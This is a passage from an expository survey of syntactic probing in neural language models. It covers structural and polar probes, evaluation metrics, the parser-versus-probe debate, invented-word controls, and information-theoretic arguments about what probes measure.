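A companion probe predicts each word's depth as `‖B′h_i‖²`, using its own matrix B′. The word with the smallest predicted depth is the root. In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues combined the two probes to get directed trees. They allowed links only from shallower words to deeper ones, then searched for the best tree that satisfied this condition.

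### Why the distance is squared

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than plain ones but did not explain why. Coenen and colleagues offered an explanation based on a way to place the words of any tree in space. The root goes at the origin, and each link gets its own vector of length 1, perpendicular to all the others. Each word is then placed at the sum of the link vectors on its path from the root.

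In the running example, call the five link vectors a (dog–barks), b (The–dog), c (cats–dog), d (near–cats) and e (the–cats):

| Word | Position | Squared length | Depth in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| barks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | a | 1 | 1 |
| The | a + b | 2 | 2 |
| cats | a + c | 2 | 2 |
| near | a + c + d | 3 | 3 |
| the | a + c + e | 3 | 3 |

By Pythagoras' theorem, a sum of m perpendicular vectors of length 1 has a squared length of m, so squared lengths equal depths. Squared distances equal tree distances for a similar reason. Subtracting one word's position from another's cancels the vectors for the links that both paths share and leaves only those for the links between the two words. For "near" and "The", the difference is (a + c + d) − (a + b) = c + d − b, which has a squared length of 3, and the path between them runs through "cats" and "dog" and has three links. The same holds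 for the other fourteen pairs.

Plain distances can't do this, even for a sentence this short. "Dog" has links to "barks", "The" and "cats", and any two of those three words are two links apart. If "dog" is one unit from both "barks" and "The", and those two words are two units from each other, "dog" must be exactly halfway between them on a straight line. By the same argument, it must also be halfway between "barks" and "cats". But then "The" and "cats" would be at the same point, although their tree distance is two.

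Coenen and colleagues proved that the recipe works for any tree of n words in n − 1 dimensions. They also note that random directions are nearly perpendicular when there are many dimensions, so a network could approximate the arrangement by adding a random step for each link, without working out the whole tree first. This makes the arrangement plausible for a network to learn, but real models only come near it. In BERT-large, the average squared length of a link ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5 depending on the grammatical relation, while the ideal is 1 for every relation.

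The recipe above is exact, so ordinary Euclidean space can hold any tree if it has enough dimensions. *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (2021) nevertheless suggests that Euclidean probes, which measure distance in that space, may underestimate the syntax in BERT because they cannot model trees. Its probe uses hyperbolic space, where the available room grows exponentially with distance from the centre, as the number of branches can in a tree. The links it predicted had a more realistic range of lengths, especially in larger trees. If hyperbolic probes do better, it is probably because they fit BERT's imperfect arrangement more easily.

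### One wrong distance

Suppose a probe gets thirteen of the fifteen distances in the running example exactly right, but predicts 0.9 instead of 2 for cats–barks and 1.1 instead of 1 for dog–barks. The spanning tree procedure accepts cats–barks first because it is the shortest. It then accepts the four pairs at distance 1: The–dog, cats–dog, near–cats and the–cats. All six words are now connected, so dog–barks would close a loop and the procedure rejects it.

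The tree has four of the five true links, a UUAS of 80%, compared with 40% for joining neighbouring words. But it lacks the subject link, so the cats wrongly appear to be the ones barking.

If the probe had predicted 1.2 for cats–barks, the tree would have been perfect, although that distance would still be wrong by 0.8. UUAS depends much more on the order of the predicted distances than on their exact values. Hewitt and Manning therefore also report a distance correlation. For each word, they rank all the other words by predicted distance and by true distance, then compare the two rankings. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical. The score also covers pairs that are not linked in the tree, such as "The" and "near".

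### Results for ELMo and BERT

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested their probes on the Penn Treebank. They compared ELMo and BERT with four baselines:

| Vectors | UUAS (%) | Distance correlation | Root found (%) | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (each word joined to the next) | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| ELMo, input layer | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Weighted average of ELMo's input layer | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
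| Untrained recurrent layer on ELMo's input layer | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

ELMo's input layer contains no information about word order, which explains why it does worse than a simple chain of neighbours. It still finds the root in 54.3% of sentences, presumably because the root is usually a verb and the probe can recognise verbs. In the weighted average, each word's vector also includes the vectors of the other words in the sentence, with weights that halve for every step away from the word.

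The fairest comparison is between ELMo's first layer and the untrained recurrent layer, because they have the same design. Training adds 17.2 points of UUAS. The untrained layer's trees were mostly chains of neighbouring words with simple deviations. The table has no untrained counterpart for BERT, so we can't calculate how much training adds to its score in the same way.

Hewitt and Manning also varied the number of rows in B, which is the number of dimensions the probe can use. UUAS stopped improving at 64 to 128 dimensions in all three models, although their vectors have 768 or 1,024. There would be more reason to suspect that the probe was doing the parsing itself if it needed the whole vector to fit the training trees.

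### What a tree adds to its pairs

In Liu and colleagues' link prediction experiments, BERT-large scored 89.6%, which is higher than its best UUAS, but the UUAS is more impressive. In link prediction, each true head only had to beat one randomly chosen word, so guessing scored 50%. In a spanning tree, a link has to beat every other pair that could connect the same two parts of the sentence. A random tree for a 20-word sentence contains on average only 10% of the true links.

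The structural probe also supports a stronger claim about the model. When it succeeds, it shows that a single transformation, the same for every sentence, places all the words so that the distances between them approximate their distances in the tree, while a successful link predictor shows only that two words' vectors are enough to tell whether the words are linked. The probe must get the distances between unlinked words right too, so "near" should be farther from "barks" than "cats" is. Hewitt and Manning call this an "extremely strict notion" of syntactic knowledge and accept that other probes would find more links.

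Some of the success comes from the tree-building procedure, though. If a probe predicts a distance of 1.05 for cats–barks and gets everything else right, a link predictor with a cut-off at 1.5 would wrongly accept the pair, while the spanning tree would leave it out because it closes a loop. The correction comes from the tree constraint, not from the model. A whole-tree score also doesn't measure the direction or type of links. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* cites a comparison of 32 models in which the score didn't predict how well a model chooses between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

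### A parser with the same matrix

Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, questioned whether a probe needs a special training objective at all. They kept the structural probe's distance function and its matrix B but trained it as a simple parser, a program for finding parse trees. The parser's loss compares two sums of predicted distances:

`loss = total length of the true tree − total length of the minimum spanning tree`

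In the example with one misplaced link, the true tree has a total length of 4 + 1.1 = 5.1 and the shortest spanning tree has a length of 4 + 0.9 = 4.9, so the loss is 0.2. If the cats–barks distance rises from 0.9 to 1.2, the true tree becomes the shortest and the loss drops to zero. The structural probe would still have an error of 0.8 on cats–barks and 0.1 on dog–barks, and training would continue to adjust both distances. This is because the structural probe has to match the distances in the true tree, while the parser only needs linked words to be close enough, and unlinked words far enough apart, for the true tree to be the shortest.

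They tested the parser and the structural probe on the last layer of multilingual BERT in nine languages. The parser had the higher UUAS in seven of them, with a lead of 11.1 points in English. The structural probe had the higher distance correlation in all nine. A researcher could therefore report either method as better by choosing the metric.

Much of the disagreement disappeared when Hall Maudslay and colleagues built the trees first and then counted distances along them. The correlations of the two methods then differed by only 0.0006 on average. The parser's raw distances had ranked unlinked words badly, but the distances along its trees did not have this problem. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively recommend UUAS, mainly because researchers understand it better.

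The better metric depends on the claim. The parser is better for measuring how many links are linearly accessible in BERT, and its lead in English suggests that the structural probe misses many of them. The distance correlation tests more directly whether the space as a whole has the geometry of a tree. A reviewer objected that the parser has the tree constraint built into its training and so can't show that the trees were already there. Hall Maudslay and colleagues replied that the structural probe learns from the same trees, converted into distances. The percentages from this experiment aren't comparable with those of Hewitt and Manning, who used different models, layers and treebanks.

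A similar trade-off appeared when White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, replaced the squared distance with a non-linear function of it:

`d(i, j) = 2 − 2·exp(−‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² / 2σ²)`

The number of trained weights stays the same. UUAS rose in all six languages they tried, from 58.0% to 62.8% in English and from 48.5% to 57.0% in Tamil. The distance correlation rose in three languages and fell in three. They concluded that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax non-linearly.

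Another explanation is that this distance can never exceed 2, so the probe can't fit long tree distances and its training concentrates on short ones, as White and colleagues observe. The parser also concentrates on links, and without any non-linearity it gained even more in English on the same kind of data. White and colleagues didn't measure selectivity, because control tasks attach random labels to word types, but a tree belongs to a sentence.

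### Trees for nonsense

A probe could also find links by meaning. Dogs bark and cats don't, so a probe that knows this much can link "dog" to "barks" without any grammar. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, removed this clue by replacing words with invented ones of the same grammatical form. Applied to the running example, the method might give:

> The plim near the croids sneaps.

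English speakers can tell that the plim is doing the sneaping. The tree is the same as before, so a probe that relies only on syntax should do equally well.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell trained the structural probe and the parser on ordinary English sentences, using vectors from BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and tested them on both ordinary sentences and sentences with invented words. With the parser, UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points on the invented words. BERT was still 20.4 points ahead of a baseline that combined static vectors with word positions, a large lead that meaning can hardly explain.

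The structural probe did much worse. BERT's distance correlation was at first only 0.078 higher than that of a baseline which ignores the words and returns the most common tree for a sentence of that length, and this lead fell by 53%, to 0.037. RoBERTa's lead fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly less than the 0.584 that comes from joining neighbouring words.

The fall doesn't necessarily mean that the models lack syntax, and Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't claim that it does. The probes were trained only on ordinary sentences and may have learned to use meaning because it was available. These words were probably new to the models too. A model that can't determine whether "sneaps" is a verb or a plural noun will have trouble with the rest of the sentence, even if it otherwise handles grammar well.

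### Phrases from neighbouring words

Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, avoided unfamiliar words by swapping in real ones that occur in the same grammatical context, as in a sentence that begins "Mr. Vinken is growth without Elsevier Hills". They also looked for constituency trees, and only 54% of the word groups in the Penn Treebank's constituency trees also occur in the dependency trees.

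Their method needs only pairs of neighbouring words. For each pair, one linear classifier predicts the label of the smallest phrase that contains both words, and another predicts how much deeper or shallower that phrase is than the one for the previous pair. For the running example, counting the sentence itself as depth 0, the right answers are:

| Neighbours | Smallest shared phrase | Its depth | Change |
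|---|---|---|---|
| The, dog | noun phrase ("The dog") | 2 | – |
| dog, near | noun phrase ("The dog near the cats") | 1 | −1 |
| near, the | prepositional phrase ("near the cats") | 2 | +1 |
| the, cats | noun phrase ("the cats") | 3 | +1 |
| cats, barks | sentence | 0 | −3 |

A third classifier labels single-word phrases, such as the verb phrase "barks". Together, the three sets of labels determine the tree.

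The trees from RoBERTa's vectors had a labelled F1 score of 82.6%, compared with 80.4% for BERT and 51.4% for a BERT model with random weights. Each classifier received the two words' vectors from several layers, concatenated. To identify the sentence as the smallest phrase containing both "cats" and "barks", a classifier must find evidence in those vectors that a long subject ends at "cats". That evidence could be traces of nearby words, so the result doesn't show that the vectors contain an already assembled tree.

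When Arps and colleagues replaced two thirds of the words in both the training and the test sentences, RoBERTa's score fell to 72.8%. The random model's score fell too, so RoBERTa's lead shrank only from 31.2 to 28.1 points. This is good evidence that most of the lead doesn't depend on plausible meanings. It doesn't directly address the invented-word test, however, because these probes were trained on nonsense. Some of the altered sentences may also have been ungrammatical.

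In a related task, Arps and colleagues also tested a classifier with only one word's vector, a control that studies of word pairs usually omit. The classifier had to label the smallest phrase containing two words, which could be anywhere in the sentence. It was right for 82.8% of pairs with both vectors, 66.5% with only the left word's vector and 40.8% with only the right word's. The second vector therefore adds at least 16 points, but the left word's vector alone is enough to label most pairs correctly.

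### Adding direction and type

The structural probe can't distinguish "The dog chased the cat" from "The cat chased the dog", since both have the same undirected tree shape with the verb in the middle. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) extends the probe to tell subjects from objects. The resulting polar probe still uses the length of B(h_i − h_j) to decide whether two words are linked, and adds the vector's direction.

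A second term in the training objective makes links of the same type point along the same line and links of different types point at right angles. After training, the researchers average the vectors for each type and label a new link with the type whose average is closest to it in angle. The head and dependent are in their usual order if the new vector points the same way as that average, and reversed if it points the opposite way.

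The stricter labelled attachment score (LAS) counts a link as correct only if its direction and type are right too. On the English Web Treebank, the polar probe's LAS was 70.2% for BERT-large, 62.9% for Llama-2-7B and 60.6% for Mistral-7B, all at layer 16. In Llama-2, this was about 90% higher than the structural probe's score, while UUAS stayed the same. The difference in LAS is unsurprising because the structural probe was not trained to find types.

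It is more interesting that UUAS didn't fall, because the two parts of the objective conflict. The running example has two determiner links, The–dog and the–cats. In the exact recipe for trees, they have perpendicular vectors b and e. If the polar probe makes both equal to b, the difference between "The" and "the" becomes (a + b) − (a + c + b) = −c. Its squared length is 1, the same as for a linked pair, though the words are three links apart. No matrix can satisfy both parts of the objective exactly in this sentence. In practice the probe satisfies both approximately, apparently without making the tree much less accurate.

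It is less clear how much of the labelling comes from context. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that two links of the same type were closer in angle than two of different types 95% of the time with the polar probe, 74% with the structural probe and 80% with the raw vectors and no probe. They suspect that the raw vectors do well because nouns, verbs and other parts of speech form clusters. None of their baselines used static word vectors, which label links well without any context.

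### Which grammar the probe learns

Hewitt and Manning hoped that predicting distances would make their probe less sensitive to disputes about which word is the head of a phrase. Kulmizev and colleagues tested this in 13 languages with two annotation schemes, Universal Dependencies and its variant Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), which makes function words the heads of their phrases.

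Under SUD, the path from "dog" to "cats" in the running example runs through "near", so the depth of the tree rises from 3 to 4. Joining neighbouring words now recovers three of the five links instead of two, so the baseline for this sentence is 60% under SUD and 40% under the other scheme.

Kulmizev and colleagues scored directed trees. With multilingual BERT, Universal Dependencies scored an average of 3 points higher than SUD at layer 7 and 4 points higher with a weighted mixture of layers. The gap was over 10 points in Italian and Japanese at the best layers, while SUD scored higher in several layers for Basque and Turkish. Giving every language the same amount of training data hardly changed the gap.

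The researchers interpret the result as a preference in the models, but it could also come from the probe. Universal Dependencies had a larger lead in languages whose trees SUD deepened more (a correlation of 0.82 across languages), and deeper trees have longer distances for the probe to fit. Conventional parsers that the researchers trained on the same treebanks did almost equally well with both schemes, at 89.9% and 89.6%. SUD trees are therefore harder to find as distances in BERT's vectors, but not in general, and the experiment doesn't show whether the vectors or the distance format is responsible.

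### Where the trees go wrong

A probe's average accuracy on ordinary text can hide systematic failures, because most links in such text are short and easy. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) looked for these failures using 80,000 artificial sentences and the English Web Treebank. They trained structural and polar probes on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large and tested whether four factors affected the probes' accuracy.

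The first was the distance between the words. They separated the subject from its verb with adverbs, which add no competing noun, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". When the two were three words apart, accuracy on the subject link had already dropped by about 40 percentage points. Adding an adverb hardly changes the tree, so a drop this large means that the probes rely heavily on words being close together.

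Accuracy also depended on depth. In "The cat that the fox chases moves", "fox" and "chases" are adjacent, and they stay adjacent when more clauses are added around them. Accuracy on this innermost link still fell as the nesting increased. In the natural sentences, the probes were no better than the raw vectors for links at depth 10.

For intervening nouns, they used sentences built like the running example. Even with one prepositional phrase, the probes tended to attach the verb both to its subject and to the noun beside it, as if "barks" were linked to both "dog" and "cats". A tree with those two links can't also link "cats" to "dog", because that would form a loop. The probes often missed the link between the preposition and its noun as well. Errors were more common when both nouns had the same number, so "The dog near the cat barks" should be harder than "The dog near the cats barks".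 Ungrammatical verb forms also increased the errors. Hewitt's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* had shown BERT-large keeping the subject close to its verb across several nouns, even with the wrong verb form, but only in a handful of illustrative sentences.

Predictability was the one factor that made little difference. The probes did about as well on words to which the model assigned a low probability as on words to which it assigned a high one. This is compatible with the sharp fall in scores on the invented-word test, because an improbable word in ordinary text is still a word the model has learned, and it has a familiar part of speech.

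Diego-Simón and colleagues stress that the probes remained far better overall than a baseline based on word distance. They offer several reasons for the failures: training data in which most links join adjacent words, syntax that a linear probe can't read, and mistakes by the models themselves. The errors with prepositional phrases were milder in BERT-large than in the much larger left-to-right models. Part of the difference is unavoidable. Compare these sentences:

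> I know the dog.
>
> I know the dog barks.

In the first sentence, "dog" is the object of "know" and one link away from it. In the second, "dog" is the subject of "barks" and two links away from "know". A left-to-right model has the same vectors for "know" and "dog" in both sentences, so a structural probe must predict the same distance between them both times and get at least one wrong.

Later work confirmed the effect of word distance and found that the variety of heads also matters. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* calculated a separate UUAS for each of 42 grammatical relations. Passive auxiliaries, as in "was eaten", were among the easiest links to recover, and adverbial clauses were among the hardest, although the two are about equally common in the data. In BERT, the average distance between the two words, the spread of those distances, and how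 varied the heads were in meaning together explained 74% of the variation in UUAS between relations. Each additional bit of variety was associated with a UUAS about 8 points lower, and the pattern held in four other models. The researchers take this as a limit on how abstractly the models represent syntax. The limit might also lie in the probe, since a single matrix might fit varied heads poorly even if the model marked the relation consistently.

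UUAS gives every true link the same credit, but the predicted distances vary in ways that the trees don't. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* measured the distance between the lower subject and its verb in questions like these:

> What did she see him eat?
>
> What did she expect him to eat?
>
> What did she think he ate?

The tree distance is 1 in all three questions. In 13 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, the probe's distance was longer in the second question than in the first and shorter in the third, at most layers. Chen and Chin, who ran the experiment, attribute this to clause boundaries that Chomsky's theory of grammar recognises and Universal Dependencies does not. The choice of words may also affect the distance. "He" is nearly always a subject and "him" is usually an object, so the probe could measure a shorter distance for "he ate", a more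 typical subject link, than for "him eat". In the second question, "to" separates the two words, which could lengthen the distance.

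## Whether a result for one unit carries over to another

Anyone who has a sentence's full tree can work out its depth and the head of every word, but most inferences in the other direction fail. Even the valid inferences depend on correct answers, and real probes make mistakes, so a probe that recovers whole trees does not make the others unnecessary.

### What one correct answer implies about another

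The fifteen tree distances of "The dog near the cats barks" determine the five links of its undirected tree, but not its depth, which also depends on which word is the root. With "barks" as the root, the deepest words are three links down, but with "dog" as the root, the same links would give a depth of two. Once we know the root, each word's depth is its distance from the root, and the tree's depth is the largest of these distances.

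A correct depth gives much less information about the tree. Six words can form 6^5 = 7,776 different trees with a root, and 3,360 of these are three links deep. No link occurs in all 3,360, so knowing the depth doesn't establish any particular link. Depth could still decide between two known candidate trees, but whoever drew up the candidates would then have supplied most of the structure. In "The dog near the cats in the garden barks", for example, the tree is four links deep if the cats are in the garden and three if the dog is.

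| If a probe gets all of this right | This follows | This stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen distances | The five links | Which word is the root |
| Fifteen distances and the root | Every head, every word's depth, the tree's depth | The types of the links |
| Six word depths | The root, the tree's depth and three links | Whether "near" and "the" depend on "The" or "cats" |
| The tree's depth | No link | 3,360 possible trees |
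| The top phrases (noun phrase, verb phrase, full stop) | No link | Where the noun phrase ends and which noun is its head |

Even the valid inferences can fail when a probe makes a single error. Suppose a probe finds four of the five links but joins "cats" to "barks" instead of joining "dog" to "barks". The tree still has a depth of three. If the probe's only mistake is to join "near" to "the" instead of "cats", the depth becomes four. Both trees have a UUAS of 80%, so we can't use the number of links a probe finds to calculate how well it would predict depth.

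Inferences from one kind of vector to another also work in only one direction. If a probe can read a property from the average of the word vectors, another probe can read it from the full set by computing the average first. Similarly, a probe on two joined vectors can do anything a probe on one of them can, by ignoring the other. But a probe's failure on the average doesn't show that the word vectors lack the information. Suppose one dimension is +1 for singular nouns, −1 for plural nouns and 0 for other words. The vectors of "dog" and "cats" then show each noun's number perfectly, but the two values cancel out when the vectors are averaged.

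### Two units in a translation network

Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016), in *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, probed word and sentence vectors from the same networks. They trained recurrent networks with two layers to translate English into French or German. Each network compresses the English sentence into its final state and produces the translation from that, so the final state is the sentence vector. The state just after each word is that word's vector. The probes were logistic regressions with these targets:

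| Unit | Target | Classes | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence vector | Active or passive voice | 2 | 9,000 |
| Sentence vector | Tense | 2 | 9,000 |
| Sentence vector | Top phrases | 20 | 9,000 |
| Word vector | Part of speech | 45 | 87,366 |
| Word vector | Smallest phrase above the word | 24 | 81,292 |

The word targets were easier to predict from the lower layer, and the sentence targets, especially tense, from the upper one. Shi and colleagues suggest that the lower layer keeps local features and the upper layer more global ones. But they changed the unit and the target together, so the upper layer might just be better at the end of a sentence, whatever the target. To separate the two explanations, they would have had to predict tense from the verb's vector as well.

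They also tried to recover whole constituency trees from the sentence vectors. They kept each encoder fixed and trained a new network on about 8.2 million parsed sentences to produce the tree from the encoder's final state. The trees had a labelled F1 score of 79.3% for the French translation system and 80.3% for the German one, compared with 89.6% for a network trained as a parser from the start. These scores overstate how well the translation systems did, because they cover only trees with the right number of words, which the systems produced for fewer than half of the 2,416 test sentences.

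The errors show that a result for one unit can be a poor predictor of the result for another. On 569 mostly short sentences, the French system's trees had 1.4 times as many errors in attaching prepositional phrases as the parser's. They had over 16 times as many errors caused by giving a phrase's head the wrong part of speech, though the parser rarely made such errors. Part of speech is among the easiest properties to read from a word's own vector, but it is where the sentence vector falls furthest behind the parser.

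### How the unit changes what context adds

Miaschi and Dell'Orletta used a linear probe to predict the same 68 sentence properties from single-word vectors and from pooled ones, on 23,943 sentences from English treebanks. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and true values, averaged over the 68 properties. The BERT vectors come from the fifth of its twelve layers, and the two pooled BERT scores are calculated from the differences they report.

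| Input | Word2vec | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Two tokens inside the sentence, probed separately | 0.19 and 0.18 | 0.53 and 0.53 |
| Last token | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Average of all tokens | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Sum of all tokens | 0.60 | 0.51 |

A probe does as well on BERT's last-token vector as on the average of all its token vectors. With Word2vec, a probe does poorly on a single token but much better on the whole sentence. Context therefore adds 0.51 to the correlation when the unit is the last token, but only 0.07 when it is the average. Most of the information about these properties in BERT's last token can also be recovered without context, if the probe can use all the words.

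This also holds for the syntactic properties alone, where the sum of Word2vec vectors reaches 0.61 and BERT's last token reaches 0.62. A sum doesn't record word order, but it reflects sentence length and the kinds of words in the sentence, which may be enough to estimate many properties of a tree.

Which unit did better varied by property, which the averages don't show. BERT's pooled vectors did better on several syntactic properties, such as the number of words per clause, where they beat single words by more than 0.10. Single words did better on many properties closer to the surface. The largest difference was for the share of full stops, probably because the last token is often a full stop.

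### Which words carry a pooled result

A pooled result may come from a few words. Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, trained probes on averages of BERT's vectors for five of the tasks by Conneau and colleagues. They then measured how much each token contributed to the probe's answer. For a linear probe with weights w, this is straightforward, because the score of an average is the average of the scores:

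`w·(h_1 + … + h_N)/N = (w·h_1 + … + w·h_N)/N`

Mohebbi and colleagues also covered other probes by using the gradient, which measures how the probability p of the correct answer changes with the average vector s. Token i's contribution is `(∂p/∂s)·h_i`.

| Task | Accuracy at layers 1, 6 and 12 | Tokens that contributed most |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 0.91, 0.78, 0.44 | In higher layers, the full stop and the marker at the end of the input |
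| Tense of the main verb | 0.87, 0.89, 0.89 | Endings such as "-ed" and "-s" |
| Number of the object | 0.82, 0.86, 0.83 | "a", "an" and the ending "-s" |
| Swapped neighbours | 0.57, 0.90, 0.89 | The swapped words |
| Swapped clauses | 0.55, 0.71, 0.72 | "and" and "but" |

The result for objects may have little to do with syntax. "A" and "an" only go with singular nouns, so their static vectors would already help the probe. The vectors of swapped words must reflect the context, though, because neither "at" nor "the" shows by itself that the two are in the wrong order.

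The swapped clauses are the best example of a sentence-level result that points to a particular word. "I cut myself and the glass broke" is grammatical but puts the events in an odd order. Mohebbi and colleagues compared sentences before and after such a swap and found that the vector of "and" or "but" changed a good deal, while the other words' vectors hardly changed. A probe that read only the conjunction's vector should be able to detect the swap, though they didn't train one.

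Contributions like these show which vectors a probe relies on. The other vectors may still contain the same information, since a probe needs only one copy. Mohebbi and colleagues also left out the subject-number task because many of its labels were wrong, with singular names such as "Jess" and "Zeus" counted as plural. This is another reason to be careful with small differences on that task.

### The argument that every unit contains the same information

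Shi and colleagues also trained a network to copy English sentences. It reproduced them almost perfectly, so its sentence vectors must have contained nearly everything about the sentence, including its voice. Yet a probe on such vectors predicted voice with 82.7% accuracy, while always answering "active" scored 82.8%. Shi and colleagues pointed out that one could still get a parse tree from the vector by decoding the sentence and running an ordinary parser on it.

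Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turned this kind of reasoning into a general objection to probing. Their argument has three premises:

1. The amount of information that a vector R contains about a property T is their mutual information, `I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)`. Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the property, measured in bits, and H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal observer who has seen the vector.
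2. A model computes R from the sentence S alone, and processing cannot add information. Therefore `I(T;R) ≤ I(T;S)`.
3. No two words, in the same sentence or in different ones, have exactly the same contextual vector. The vector therefore identifies the sentence and the word's position in it, so nothing is lost and `I(T;R) ≥ I(T;S)`.

It follows that I(T;R) = I(T;S), so we know before running any experiment that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does.

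The third premise applies even to a single word. If BERT's vector for "near" in the running example occurs in no other sentence, an ideal probe could use it to look up the sentence and return the whole tree. A sentence vector unique to its sentence, the vector of one word and the vectors of two words would then all contain the same information, so testing whether that information is present could not distinguish the three units.

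Pimentel and colleagues also conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find. A probe's average loss is never lower than the conditional entropy H(T|R), so a weak probe can only underestimate the information in the representation. On this view, there is no difference between a representation that encodes a task and a probe that learns it, and no reason to prefer a probe for its selectivity.

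Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show how far real probes are from ideal ones. The researchers trained multilayer probes on multilingual BERT in eleven languages and compared them with probes on fastText, a method for making static word vectors. For parts of speech, BERT's vectors gave more information than fastText's in only five languages. In Turkish they gave 0.13 bits less, which is impossible for ideal probes because a contextual vector also identifies the word. For labelling dependencies from the vectors of a word and its head, BERT's vectors gave more information in all eleven languages, with the largest gain in English, 0.55 bits out of 4.48. The researchers attribute the negative results to the difficulty of learning the right functions from limited data.

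### Whether the vectors really lose nothing

Static vectors don't satisfy the third premise, because they ignore context. For contextual vectors, Pimentel and colleagues only argued that an exact match is extremely unlikely.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that the map from a text to its last-token vector in a left-to-right Transformer is almost surely injective, meaning that different texts get different vectors. The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum text length, random starting weights drawn from a continuous distribution, a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1, and components that are all real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness.

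The proof treats the squared distance between any two texts' last vectors as a function of the model's weights. Because this function is real-analytic, it is zero either for all weights or only on a set that randomly drawn weights have no chance of landing in. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that give the two texts different last vectors. They then show that randomly drawn weights still have no chance of landing in that set after gradient descent.

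They also compared 100,000 texts in about 5 billion pairs and found no collisions, meaning different texts with the same vector, in any model or layer. From GPT-2's vectors, they recovered 100 texts of 20 tokens each exactly. Their algorithm needs the vectors at every position of a layer. It goes through the text from left to right, runs candidate tokens through the model and keeps the one whose vector matches. Unlike a small probe, this procedure contains the entire language model.

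The theorem describes idealised training. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) notes that similar guarantees don't cover common practices such as clipping gradients or training with low-precision numbers. In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen models, von Strauss found no collisions at full precision or when rounding the internal vectors to 8 bits, but a few at 4 bits. So the premise seems to hold in practice for the last token of these models, though no test can cover all possible texts. The theorem doesn't cover BERT, because BERT reads in both directions.

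In a left-to-right model, a word's vector cannot contain information that only later words determine, so no probe can recover that information from it. Nikolaou and colleagues' conclusion that a probe's failure never means the information is missing is therefore too strong for words in the middle of a sentence. Some units in these models do differ in whether information is present at all. The last token's vector can identify the whole sentence, but if "dog" is the second word, its vector can identify only the first two words.

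The theorem also applies to untrained models with random weights. If we considered only whether information is present, training would have added nothing at the last token.

### Ease of extraction

The usual reply is that probing measures how easily a probe can extract the information. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) compares an encrypted document with a readable copy. Both have the same mutual information with the document's topic, but only because mutual information is defined without any limit on computation, including the computation needed to break the encryption. Giving every possible sentence its own number would also preserve all the information, but those numbers would be a less useful representation of syntax than BERT's vectors.

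Hewitt and colleagues therefore reject the first premise. They use a measure from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), which limits the observer to a chosen family of probes V, such as all linear ones:

`H_V(T|R) = lowest average loss of any probe in V that reads R`

`I_V(R→T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|R)`

H_V(T) is the lowest loss without access to R. If V contains every possible function, I_V equals mutual information. With a smaller V, processing can increase the usable information, because a network can compute functions that the probe can't. The copying network's vectors contained the voice of the sentence but gave a linear probe almost no usable information about it.

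Pimentel and colleagues accepted ease of extraction as a reasonable aim but said that researchers lacked a rigorous definition of it. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, called the earlier conclusion "rather unintuitive" and proposed a measure based on what an observer with limited data can learn. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the vectors, which also reflects the effort of training a good probe. Extraction can therefore count as easy because it takes a simple function, few examples or a short description, and two units could rank differently depending on the measure.

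With a fixed family of probes, the choice of unit matters again, because comparing units shows where a property is easiest to read. If a linear probe can read the subject's grammatical number from the vector for "barked" but not from the one for "near", the model has made the number accessible at the verb, even if an ideal observer could identify the whole sentence from either vector. This is a weaker claim than saying that the number is stored only at the verb.

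The choice of unit also affects which form of encoding is tested. A linear probe on an average succeeds only if adding up one score per word gives the answer. A bilinear probe on a pair tests for a match between two vectors, and the structural probe tests for distances. According to Hewitt and colleagues, choosing a family of probes amounts to a hypothesis about form. The same is true of choosing the input, since a relation between "dog" and "barks" may be easy to read from their two vectors and very hard to read from their average.

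### Making a fair comparison

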